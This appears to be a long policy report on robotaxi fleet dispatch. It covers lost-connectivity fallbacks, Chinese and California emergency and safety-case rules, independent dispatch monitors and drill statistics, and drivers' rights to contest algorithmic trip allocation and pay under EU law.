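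The car shouldn't react to every brief loss of signal, such as a minute in a tunnel. After a set time, perhaps two minutes, an empty car would go to its reserved place. A car with a passenger could finish a short trip on ordinary streets or stop where the passenger can get out safely. A car would stop in a lane only if its driving system failed or it couldn't reach anywhere better. Zhou's car warned of a problem for more than ten minutes before it stopped. If the same fault caused the warning, the car had plenty of time to leave the elevated road.

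Such a drive should be short because a car without a connection doesn't receive new road closures, and its passenger can't call for help through it. An attack on the operator's systems could also have caused the loss, in which case the car's latest instructions may be false. The car should therefore store its emergency instructions where an ordinary dispatch message can't change them.

A second mobile network helps only if the fault is in the first. If the operator's cloud platform fails, the car can't reach it over either network. The California rules require companies that test driverless cars to monitor them over a redundant network. The companies must also describe what the car can do when the link fails and how staff will support it after it stops, including how many people will respond, from where and how fast. These requirements are useful, but a company can meet them by describing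 its response to a single stopped car. The state should also ask how the company would respond if a hundred cars stopped at once.

### China's new standard

China was already preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving when the Wuhan cars stopped. It covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver under the conditions they are built for. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes draft rules from February that would require a Level 3 car to carry out a minimal risk strategy if its driver doesn't respond. This could include moving out of the way of traffic.

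According to the article on the first 100 days after the stoppage, the draft submitted for approval in June required a driving system to rely on its own onboard capabilities to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) records that the ministry published this draft on 17 June and allowed one week for comments.

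The government approved the final version, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The ministry's summary, carried in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), confirms that the standard sets requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimal risk strategy. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. Neither account quotes the clause on lost communication, so the final rule may differ from the June wording.

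Even under the June wording, a company could argue that stopping in the lane is a reasonable response. But the standard also requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, who wouldn't normally stop in the middle lane of a ring road because their phone had lost its signal. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists Baidu's Apollo unit among the organisations that drafted the standard, so Baidu should know what its cars will have to do.

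Local rules can add requirements for the operator. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes measures in Shanghai that took effect on 30 October 2026. They require a driverless test or demonstration vehicle to respond to a failure by minimising risk, and the company to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. Meeting that deadline is easy for one car, but if a hundred stopped at once, the company would need either a hundred crews or cars that can clear the road by themselves.

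### California's two-minute directive

In California, an emergency official can order a fleet out of an area by sending the operator a message called an emergency geofencing directive, which the operator must pass on to its cars. The legislature created this power in 2024, and the emergency response provisions of the new regulations took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The two-minute limit applies to the operator, which must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw. Some press reports present this as a deadline for the cars. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* says that vehicles "must immediately exit the area", and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* could easily be read to mean that the cars must leave within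 two minutes. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the duty correctly.

A fire crew could wait longer than two minutes for cars to leave, because the two-minute rule covers only the time the operator takes to send the order. Suppose an official closes an area 1 kilometre across, and the operator takes the full two minutes. A car that then has to cross the whole area at 23 km/h needs another 2.6 minutes, so it leaves nearly five minutes after the official's message. In a traffic jam it could take much longer. If the mobile network is down, the operator can send the order on time without any car receiving it.

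The California DMV's first draft was stricter. It defined an avoidance area as a place where driverless vehicles may not operate until the agency that sent the message allows them back. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says it agreed with commenters who objected that the draft went beyond the statute, so it adopted the statute's wording.

The stricter version would have made the operator responsible for the result, which is what the fire crew cares about. But an operator can't make a car leave through blocked streets. A ban on operating inside the area might also have encouraged a company to switch its cars off there, which would be the worst outcome for the crew. A better rule might keep the two-minute duty and also require the operator to tell the official which cars are still inside and why.

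The change also affects how a closure ends. In the first draft, the area stayed closed until the agency cleared it. Now each message must include an initial duration, which the official can extend. A forgotten message therefore won't close a street indefinitely, but a street may reopen to robotaxis during a long fire because nobody had time to extend the order. An operator could avoid this by asking the agency before sending cars back.

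### False or conflicting messages, and passengers on board

The regulation's non-exhaustive list of who may send a directive names emergency dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, including police, fire and ambulance staff. They can identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and the statute allows them to use commonly available means of communication, according to Counsel Stack.

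This makes the system easy to use in an emergency, but also makes false messages easier to send. Neither the definition of a message nor the two-minute duty includes a way to check who sent it. The attackers who used false orders to send taxis to one part of Moscow could have used a system like this to clear driverless cars from a district.

The operator can do most of the checking beforehand. Once officials notify it that they want to start sending messages, it has 30 business days to give them the information they need. During that time it can register the officials' phone numbers and email addresses, agree on a code with them and run a test. Cities should give notice early, because 30 business days is about six weeks and an earthquake could happen in that time.

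If a message still looks doubtful, the operator should usually obey it and check afterwards. Ignoring a real order could block an ambulance, while obeying a hoax that closes a few streets for ten minutes only loses some rides. Obeying an order to leave half the city is riskier, because moving hundreds of cars at once could cause a jam. The operator still has to issue the direction within two minutes, but it can call the agency back at the same time and send the cars out in stages.

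Two genuine messages can also conflict. The fire department may tell cars to leave a neighbourhood while the police close the only road out of it. If the software treats both the neighbourhood and the road as closed, cars outside can stay away, but cars inside have no permitted exit. Those cars should park off the road while staff ask the agencies which route to open. The software shouldn't choose by itself which order to break.

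The order to leave is harder to carry out when a car has passengers. The car should normally take them out of the area before it stops, even if their destination is inside. It should tell them why the route has changed and let them speak to a person. Letting them out at the boundary might be fine near a burst water main but dangerous near a wildfire. Someone waiting inside the area for a pick-up also loses the ride, possibly just when they need to get away. The directive covers only leaving or avoiding an area, so a city that wants robotaxis to help with an evacuation must arrange that separately with the operator.

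### Keeping cars off flood-prone roads

An operator can also restrict its fleet without an official's order. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into standing water and was swept into a creek. In Austin, people filmed other Waymo cars stalled after driving onto flooded streets. SFist reports that federal regulators opened an investigation and that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May.

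Waymo had designed these cars to slow down at a possible flood, but not necessarily to stop. SFist suggests that this was an overcorrection after some earlier cars stopped in traffic for small puddles. This setting is hard to get right for a single car because the surface of the water doesn't show its depth. A car that stops too readily blocks the road whenever it rains, but one that drives into deep water may float away.

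As part of its remedy, Waymo kept cars off roads where flash floods may occur, so fewer of them would have to make this judgement. It also suspended service in San Antonio but kept operating in the Bay Area, where it planned to repair each car when it next returned to the depot. Restricting where cars go can protect the whole fleet before every car has been repaired.

The restriction leaves people who live on those roads without the service when walking or waiting for a bus is most unpleasant. It has to take effect before the water rises, but a storm can cut the mobile network, so the cars should store the list of flood-prone roads. If a car detects heavy rain and has no connection, it can then treat those roads as closed and choose a stopping place on higher ground.

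## Writing the safety case

Waymo's restriction on flood-prone roads works only if its list of roads is complete, every car has the current copy and the software applies it in time. An operator can set out such conditions, and its reasons for believing they hold, in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways, oil platforms and nuclear plants had safety cases long before driverless cars did.

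### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "during a storm, no car enters a road on the flood list". The argument for this claim is that each car stores the list and treats those roads as closed when it detects heavy rain. The evidence might include test drives in the rain and a log of which cars received the latest list.

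The writers then look for defeaters, the safety engineers' term for doubts that could defeat the argument. For example, rain in the hills may flood an underpass where no rain is falling, so the car detects no rain. The operator could respond by adding data from river gauges, or by narrowing the claim to roads where it is raining. If the operator can't resolve the doubt, it should leave the doubt in the document so that the person approving the service knows about it.

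"Dispatch never puts more than six cars on the street outside the fire station" is a much better claim than "Our fleet is safe" because a single log entry could prove it wrong. No particular test could refute the broader claim.

### What the standards cover

Most standards for driverless vehicles were written for the vehicle itself, so an operator can follow them closely and still say little about dispatch in the safety case. The table gives the edition of each standard. TS means technical specification and PAS means publicly available specification, both of which need less international agreement than a full ISO standard.

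| Standard | What it covers | Dispatch and remote operations |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition, 2023 | The whole safety argument for a product that runs without human supervision | Can include both, but not how well human operators perform |
| ISO 26262, second edition, 2018 | Hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Vehicle only |
| ISO 21448, 2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault, from a function's limits or foreseeable misuse | Written for functions installed in vehicles |
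| ISO 34502, 2022 | Scenario-based testing of driving systems on limited-access highways | Vehicle only |
| ISO/TS 5083, 2025 | Design and testing of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles | Mainly the vehicle |
| ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 | Errors in AI components, including those caused by training data | AI installed in vehicles, so not a dispatch agent on a server |
| United Nations rules, 2026 | Safety management, a safety case and monitoring for driving systems | Refer to remote support but centre on the vehicle |

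UL 4600 is the best fit for a fleet. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) allows the "item" under assessment to include services and support processes that affect safety. The item can also be a team of vehicles designed to work as a whole, provided this doesn't make any one vehicle less safe. An operator could therefore define the item as the fleet plus its dispatch system. The operator would still need a separate argument that its remote staff pay attention, because the standard leaves out the risk that people add or remove when they drive a vehicle or monitor the system. UL also says its requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient.

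The two older ISO standards make a distinction that is useful for dispatch. ISO 26262 addresses faults, such as a crash of the dispatch software. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as a dispatcher sending forty cars to one street because every trip is profitable. The Waymo cars that waited for confirmation at dark signals in San Francisco are another example of the second kind, and an operator that looked only for faults would have found nothing wrong with them.

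### The United Nations rules and credible simulation

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules consist of two parallel texts. Under one, a government authority approves vehicle types and reviews the safety case, while under the other a designated assessor reviews it.

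The type-approval text will take longer to enter into force than the month or so that UN News expected for the rules. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of the member countries object.

These rules barely cover dispatch. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the driving system as performing the "tactical and operational functions" of driving, such as planning a lane change and steering through it. Engineers put decisions about where and when a vehicle should go in a third group, called strategic functions. The California DMV's January 2026 draft makes the same division, excluding trip scheduling and the choice of destinations from the driving task. A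 manufacturer could therefore write a complete UN safety case without mentioning the software that dispatches its cars.

The UN text only partly covers remote assistance. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which summarises a proposal to fix this in the next version. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposed clarification that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing, and calls this a developing area.

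The rules on simulation would transfer to dispatch more easily. Manufacturers must show that their virtual tests are credible. This requirement builds on earlier UN practice, as a regulation on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex already has an annex on assessing virtual tools. The UN approach covers what a simulator can represent, how closely it matches real measurements, whether its data and code are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the question. A dispatch simulator with fixed travel times could reproduce waiting times accurately and still fail on what it can represent and whether it suits the question, because it can't represent a blocked street. DiDi's City A simulator would have trouble meeting the criterion on data and code, because the same model both scored the matches and generated their outcomes.

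Assessors can also run their own tests. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they may choose scenarios with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind, and virtual tests should stay within the simulator's capability. A city could similarly test a dispatch claim by picking a street and time that the operator hadn't prepared for.

### California's safety case

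California's April 2026 regulations require a company to describe its safety case when it applies for a permit. The DMV defines a safety case as an argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase matters for fleets because a car that delays an ambulance may make an injury worse without hitting anyone.

The description must cover five areas of safety, including AI safety and operational safety, and 14 further elements. A company may leave out an element that doesn't apply, but must justify the omission. Several elements concern the fleet. The part on intended use may include the expected number of vehicles and the likely hazards. The part on remote operations must give the average and maximum network delay, and the part on incidents must explain how the company tests its response plans, for instance through dry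 runs.

The listed elements don't include dispatch software. The regulations count dispatching as "remote operations support" only when a person at a remote location does it. An operator could reasonably include its dispatch agent under operational safety or AI safety, and the department could ask about it. But a company that left it out might argue, with some justification, that it had covered every listed element.

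The law firm Covington expects the department to judge the substance of these cases, perhaps with outside experts. This is a large change from the voluntary self-assessments that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has encouraged for nearly a decade. Companies tended to submit general descriptions of their products, which NHTSA neither approved nor commented on. Some commenters objected that California was asking for more than a safety case as UL 4600 defines it, but the department rejected this. It also left "unreasonable risk" undefined.

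In its stated reasons, the California DMV says that no single standard covers all of automated driving, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used. It asks companies to describe how the evidence supports the case rather than submit all of the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". This is practical for a small department, but a description can make weak evidence seem strong. The department could choose three claims from each application and ask for all the evidence for them.

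Federal guidance may eventually cover more of how fleets operate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is considering guidance chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and operational oversight, and fleet operations. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### What outsiders can check at Waymo

Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* explains how the company builds and judges a safety case, but doesn't supply the full evidence for one. The overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The paper groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour on the road or the running of the service. Dispatch and remote assistance fit naturally in the last group.

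An outside reader can therefore check whether the method makes sense. Companies must report crashes to federal regulators, so researchers can also count them and compare the rates with those of human drivers. Researchers can learn a good deal from crash rates about how each car drives, but the rates don't change when a fleet blocks three fire engines without hitting anything.

Outsiders have mostly relied on other people's records to assess the fleet's behaviour. San Francisco could compare Waymo's account of the blackout with its own hotline records, but it couldn't check how long the stops lasted or whether there were enough remote staff. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could examine all this, though the public would have to trust the auditor's conclusion.

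### A worked case for a road closure

The following example is a small part of a safety case, for a single dispatch claim:

*From two minutes after the operator receives a valid closure order until the closure ends, the dispatch system starts no new trip with a pick-up, drop-off or planned route inside the closed area.*

"Trip" here includes empty drives for repositioning and charging. Cars already inside the area or on their way to it need a separate claim. The two minutes match California's limit for passing an emergency geofencing directive to the fleet.

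The argument has four steps:

1. The software turns the order into the right area on the map.
2. The dispatcher and the route planner both receive that area within two minutes.
3. The dispatcher discards every possible trip that touches the area.
4. A separate check rejects any such trip that the dispatcher proposes anyway.

Each step is open to doubt. A street name may exist in two parts of the city. The route planner may receive the closure late and send a trip between two open districts through the closed one. A car may also change its route after it sets off, which the dispatcher's records wouldn't show. The operator therefore needs to compare the claim with where cars actually went.

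| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated closures of different sizes, places and times | The dispatcher discards forbidden trips even during surges in demand | That real orders arrive, and that the simulator's map matches the city |
| 300 live drills, with test orders from officials' own phones | The whole sequence works, from the order to the cars | That it works in a disaster, with a failing network and several orders at once |
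| An independent check while the service runs | A bad decision by the dispatch agent doesn't reach a car | That the check has the right closure, if its data come from the same source |
| Logs of every real closure, including car positions | The system worked on those days | That it will work in situations that haven't happened yet, or that nobody recorded |

Engineers should run many of the simulations with the independent check switched off. Otherwise the check could hide the dispatcher's faults, and the operator would discover them only when the check failed.

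The drills also require a compromise between disruption and realism. Each one closes some streets to the fleet for a few minutes, so the operator will prefer small areas at quiet times, but real closures are often large and happen at busy times. A few disruptive drills at rush hour would probably add more to the safety case than another hundred at four in the morning.

### What 300 successful drills prove

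Suppose all 300 drills succeed. If each drill has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1% per drill, or roughly 3 divided by the number of drills. To lower it to 0.1%, the operator would need nearly 3,000 drills without a failure. A single failure in 300 drills would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

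A 1% bound is not very reassuring for a busy city, because with 200 closures a year it still allows an average of two failures a year. The operator can't claim much more from drills alone, so the case also needs the independent check.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If an operator sends one test order to 300 cars, they all rely on the same server, map and interpretation of the order. Even if all 300 cars succeed, the operator has run only one test for faults in those shared parts, not 300. For example, the closure service might fail on 2% of days and affect every car when it does.

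| How the operator collects 300 successes | Chance of missing the shared fault | 95% upper bound on shared faults, per day |
|---|---|---|
| One car on each of 300 days | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30 cars on each of 10 days | 82% | 26% |
| 300 cars on one day | 98% | 95% |

Shared faults also change how much harm a failure does. If 300 cars each ignore a closure 1% of the time, independently, an average of three enter the closed area, and almost never as many as forty. If a shared fault makes all 300 ignore the same 1% of closures, the average is still three cars per closure, but all 300 enter whenever the fault occurs. A safety case that reports only the failure rate per car would give the same 1% for both fleets.

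Even 300 separate days aren't fully independent if the software, the map and the staff stay the same. A fault that appears only when two closures overlap won't show up in drills with one closure at a time. The operator should vary the conditions and record which combinations it has tried.

### The traffic-signal conflict monitor

Cities have long had a separate check of this kind at signal-controlled junctions. A controller, which may run complicated software, decides when each light turns green. In a typical American signal cabinet, another device, called a conflict monitor, measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lights. Engineers program it with the traffic movements that can safely have a green light together. If it detects two conflicting greens for around half a second, it disconnects the controller's normal output and switches the junction to flashing lights until a technician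 resets the monitor.

The monitor's checks don't depend on how the controller computes its commands, so the city can replace the timing software, or let a learning system adjust it, and the monitor will still apply the same short list. It also measures what the lights receive, so it can detect a damaged wire or switch even when the controller's commands are correct.

A dispatch equivalent would be a small program on separate servers that no learned component can alter. Every assignment would pass through it before reaching a car. It would store the current closures and the maximum number of cars for each street, and reject any assignment that violated them. It would also track the cars' reported positions, as the monitor tracks the voltage, and raise an alarm if a car entered a closed area that the dispatcher had reported as avoided.

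The list of conflicting greens at a junction changes only when engineers redesign the junction, but road closures change by the minute. The dispatch monitor needs its own connection to the emergency officials' messages, because if it copies the dispatcher's list, it will also copy any errors in it.

A monitor adds less protection when it shares causes of failure with the dispatcher. Suppose each fails to enforce a closure 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a fifth of the dispatcher's failures come from a wrong map that the monitor also uses, both fail together at least 1 time in 500, which is at least twenty times as often.

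The two systems also need different fallbacks. Flashing lights slow traffic but give drivers a familiar rule to follow. A dispatch monitor that has lost its closure feed should stop new trips and let the cars finish their current ones or find legal parking, because stopping every car where it is would block the streets, as in Wuhan.

Finally, an engineer can check every pair of movements at a junction because there are few of them, but a city has thousands of streets, and the number of cars that makes a street dangerous depends on its width, the hour and whether a fire engine has to get through. The monitor can enforce a few clear limits well, but it can't determine whether the fleet's overall behaviour is sensible. If engineers keep adding rules to the monitor, it will become as hard to check as the dispatcher.

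### The paperwork objection

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people responsible had treated it as a paperwork exercise. Many assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the case missed the hazard that destroyed it.

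Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the related criticism that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A robotaxi company also has a commercial reason to finish its safety case, and can cite millions of uneventful rides in it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and more concerned with risk. Other defenders of safety cases answer Leveson by giving the search for doubts to people who didn't write the case and gain nothing from its approval. In the closure example, these reviewers might send an order with a misspelt street name, or close an area during a software update. Reviewers should also be suspicious of a long case with no open doubts.

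These replies work better for claims that outsiders can test. A fire department can send an unannounced drill message and check whether new cars turn up, however well the operator has written its case. It has little way to test a claim that the company has a strong safety culture. The objection is therefore a good reason to build the case from specific claims like the one about closures, and to give less weight to other claims.

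### Keeping the case valid while the agent learns

When a dispatcher learns during service, evidence gathered in the morning may no longer apply by the afternoon. The California DMV expects companies to refine the safety case throughout the driving system's life. It also requires an updated safety case when a company applies to amend certain conditions of its deployment permit. Small daily changes in a learned value are unlikely to trigger such an application.

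The operator has to repeat its scenario tests for any claim that depends on the learned values, such as a claim about average waits in quiet districts. The claim about closures depends mainly on the independent check, which learning doesn't change.

But changing the agent can still let more forbidden trips past a fixed check. Suppose the check misses 1% of forbidden trips, and the agent proposes five of them during each closure. On average, one trip gets through every 20 closures. If an update makes the agent propose 500 per closure, an average of five get through each time, even though the check hasn't changed. The operator should therefore count the trips that the check rejects and treat a sudden rise as a reason to restore the earlier agent.

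The safety case should also list the assumptions behind each claim, such as the software version, the map supplier, the fleet size and how fast the learned values may change. Where possible, a program should check these assumptions while the service runs. If closure orders start taking three minutes to reach the dispatcher, a claim that assumes faster delivery no longer holds, and staff should know before the next review. Fleet growth can also invalidate the case, since an argument about remote assistance that held for 130 cars may fail for 800 even if the software hasn't changed.

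The safety case should specify in advance what the operator will do if an assumption fails. For the closure claim, the operator might freeze the agent's values, stop new trips near any active closure and have a person confirm each order by telephone until the fault is fixed. Otherwise the operator will have to decide during an emergency, with hundreds of cars on the road, whether the safety case still applies.

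## Giving drivers a way to contest dispatch decisions

In a fleet with human drivers, the software that assigns trips also affects how much each driver earns. A mistaken record can reduce a driver's income even when the dispatch system satisfies every claim in its safety case. A driver who disagrees with a decision needs an explanation she can check and a way to reach someone with the authority to change the result.

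### Decisions that affect a driver's income

The most common decision is whether to offer a driver a trip. She may be a candidate for several requests in one matching cycle and receive none, and she usually can't find out which trips she missed. The order of offers matters too, because a driver further down the list gets the trip only if the drivers ahead of her refuse it. Repositioning advice can waste her fuel and time if too many other drivers follow it. Suspension is much rarer, but it immediately stops her income from the platform.

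Drivers also worry that refusing a trip will reduce later offers. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues held workshops with Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. One driver described refusing two trips, getting no more offers and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver would then accept the next trip whether or not it suited them.

A dispatcher can have this effect without any rule that punishes refusals. For example, DiDi weights matches by the estimated chance that the driver will accept. If refusals lower that estimate, they also lower the driver's chance of getting the next trip. Drivers who share a platform with robotaxis could be at a further disadvantage, because robotaxis almost never refuse.

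### Why a single match is hard to explain

Suppose Elena is two minutes from a passenger and Karim is four minutes away, but the dispatcher gives Karim the trip because the learned value of her location is 12 and his is only 7. The difference of 5 outweighs his longer pick-up.

The operator could accurately tell Elena that she had better prospects where she was, but this wouldn't help her much. The estimate of 12 summarises thousands of trips by other drivers, so she has no particular event to dispute. Even if she then waits 40 minutes, the estimate may still be right on average.

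The dispatcher matches requests in batches, so a new request a few streets away can change which driver gets an earlier one. If the dispatcher's learned values update during service, an engineer who reruns the batch the next morning may get a different result.

An operator can still tell Elena what change would have given her the trip. To find out, engineers restore the saved batch with its original values, change one input and run the matching again.

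### What drivers' own records show about pay

Binns and colleagues also audited Uber's pay with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers used their legal right to a copy of their personal data, and 258 of them contributed records of over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared pay before and after February 2023, when Uber announced dynamic pricing in London. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

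Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a trip until drop-off. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that time spent waiting for an offer also counts.

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

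These figures are before costs such as fuel and insurance. They imply that drivers spent about 60% of their time on trips or pick-ups before the change and 53% afterwards, so most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber had already responded to press reports that it sometimes took almost half the fare, saying this was not the case over a whole week and that its share had been stable for years. The audit partly supports this, because the mean share stayed at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. The amount it kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

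Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a while. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips predicted pay for 2023 trips far less accurately than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it again.

The audit can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and having more drivers would also make each driver wait longer for work. The participants were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to join.

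In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay plus $2.82 in tips. Base pay was about 55% of what passengers paid, though some of the rest may have gone to taxes and other fees. Binns and colleagues report that the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

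### Unequal earnings under learned matching

Neither audit separates the effect of learned dispatch from that of pricing. In DiDi's live trials, learned matching raised total driver income on average, but some drivers can still earn less.

Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021) report in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* that AI-based matching can spread income unequally among drivers. When they added fairness between drivers to the objective, the system served more riders than leading methods, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. Operators therefore don't always have to serve fewer riders to make pay fairer.

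They also tested a scheme in which drivers pay part of their income into a common fund. Suppose two drivers earn 200 and 100, each pays in a fifth, and they split the fund equally. They end up with 190 and 110, so the gap shrinks, but each still earns more by taking more trips.

An operator may be able to reduce inequality without retraining its agent. In *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023) add a fairness incentive to the matching step. They prove that, under mild conditions, the incentive improves the result for the worst-off individual.

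Drivers' incomes can also be unequal without a learned agent. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) simulated automated matching and found larger gaps when there were more taxis per request. The gaps would even out in the long run, but a driver having a bad month might work unsafe amounts of overtime.

Discrimination by passengers is harder to detect. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (Xu and Xu, 2020) models passengers who cancel more often when they get a driver from a particular demographic group. A learned dispatcher could make this worse if it predicts cancellations from each driver's history, because it would then send fewer trips to drivers whom passengers have already treated unfairly. One driver's appeal is unlikely to reveal this, so the operator has to compare cancellations and offers across many drivers.

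### Article 22 and the Amsterdam rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. European privacy regulators treat this as a general ban with a few exceptions, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must still let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

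In dispatch, it is hard to decide whether a match affects a driver significantly. Missing one €10 trip may not, but a system that assigns every trip affects most of the driver's income.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 in three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes one case in which drivers asked how Uber matches trips in batches, sets prices and calculates average ratings, and the Ola case, in which drivers asked about trip allocation, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the court ruled largely in the drivers' favour. The court accepted that ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings, fraud scores and deactivations could meet the test for automated decisions.

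The other Uber case concerned four drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber sent three of them messages without specific details and told all four that the decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the reviews little more than symbolic. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information drivers needed to understand a decision, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports.

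Uber didn't fully comply. In October 2023 a district court ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to explain the dismissal of two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). That equals 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day.

In a 2026 collective claim, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber's automated pay-setting and trip allocation themselves break the ban in Article 22. If a court agreed, Uber couldn't comply by having staff approve each match, because matching is too fast for human review. Uber would probably have to rely on the exception for contracts and give drivers a genuine way to contest the results.

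The law gives limited guidance on what makes a review genuine. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers software that makes or supports decisions about access to work and the price of individual assignments. A platform therefore can't avoid the directive's rules by having a person approve whatever the software recommends.

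| Situation | What the platform must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The software takes or supports a decision | An explanation and a contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| The platform suspends an account or refuses payment | Written reasons | The day the decision takes effect |
| The driver requests a review | A precise written reply | Two weeks after it receives the request |
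| A decision infringed the driver's rights | A correction, or compensation if it can't correct the decision | Two weeks after the decision |

Read literally, the last deadline can expire before a driver has requested a review. National laws could fix this by adding a deadline that starts when the driver makes the request.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms must also disclose the main parameters their software uses and the relative importance of each, including how a driver's behaviour affects decisions. A platform that predicts refusals would probably have to tell drivers that it does, though this general information wouldn't explain why a driver lost a particular trip.

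Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Drivers also get free tools for transferring their data, which would make audits like the British one easier in EU countries. Courts can order platforms to disclose confidential evidence.

The right to explanation and review doesn't apply to "business users" as defined in a 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on complaints. This may exclude some self-employed drivers, although they are among the people most likely to need the right.

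The directive requires national legislation, and most states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had transposed it and that eight states hadn't published a draft. Two days after the deadline, 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) added Lithuania to the list, citing EUobserver. It also reported that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

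Germany's labour ministry said the government was still discussing the law, according to dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). According to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, Spain and Belgium already had laws presuming that platform workers are employees. That presumption is separate from the right to an explanation.

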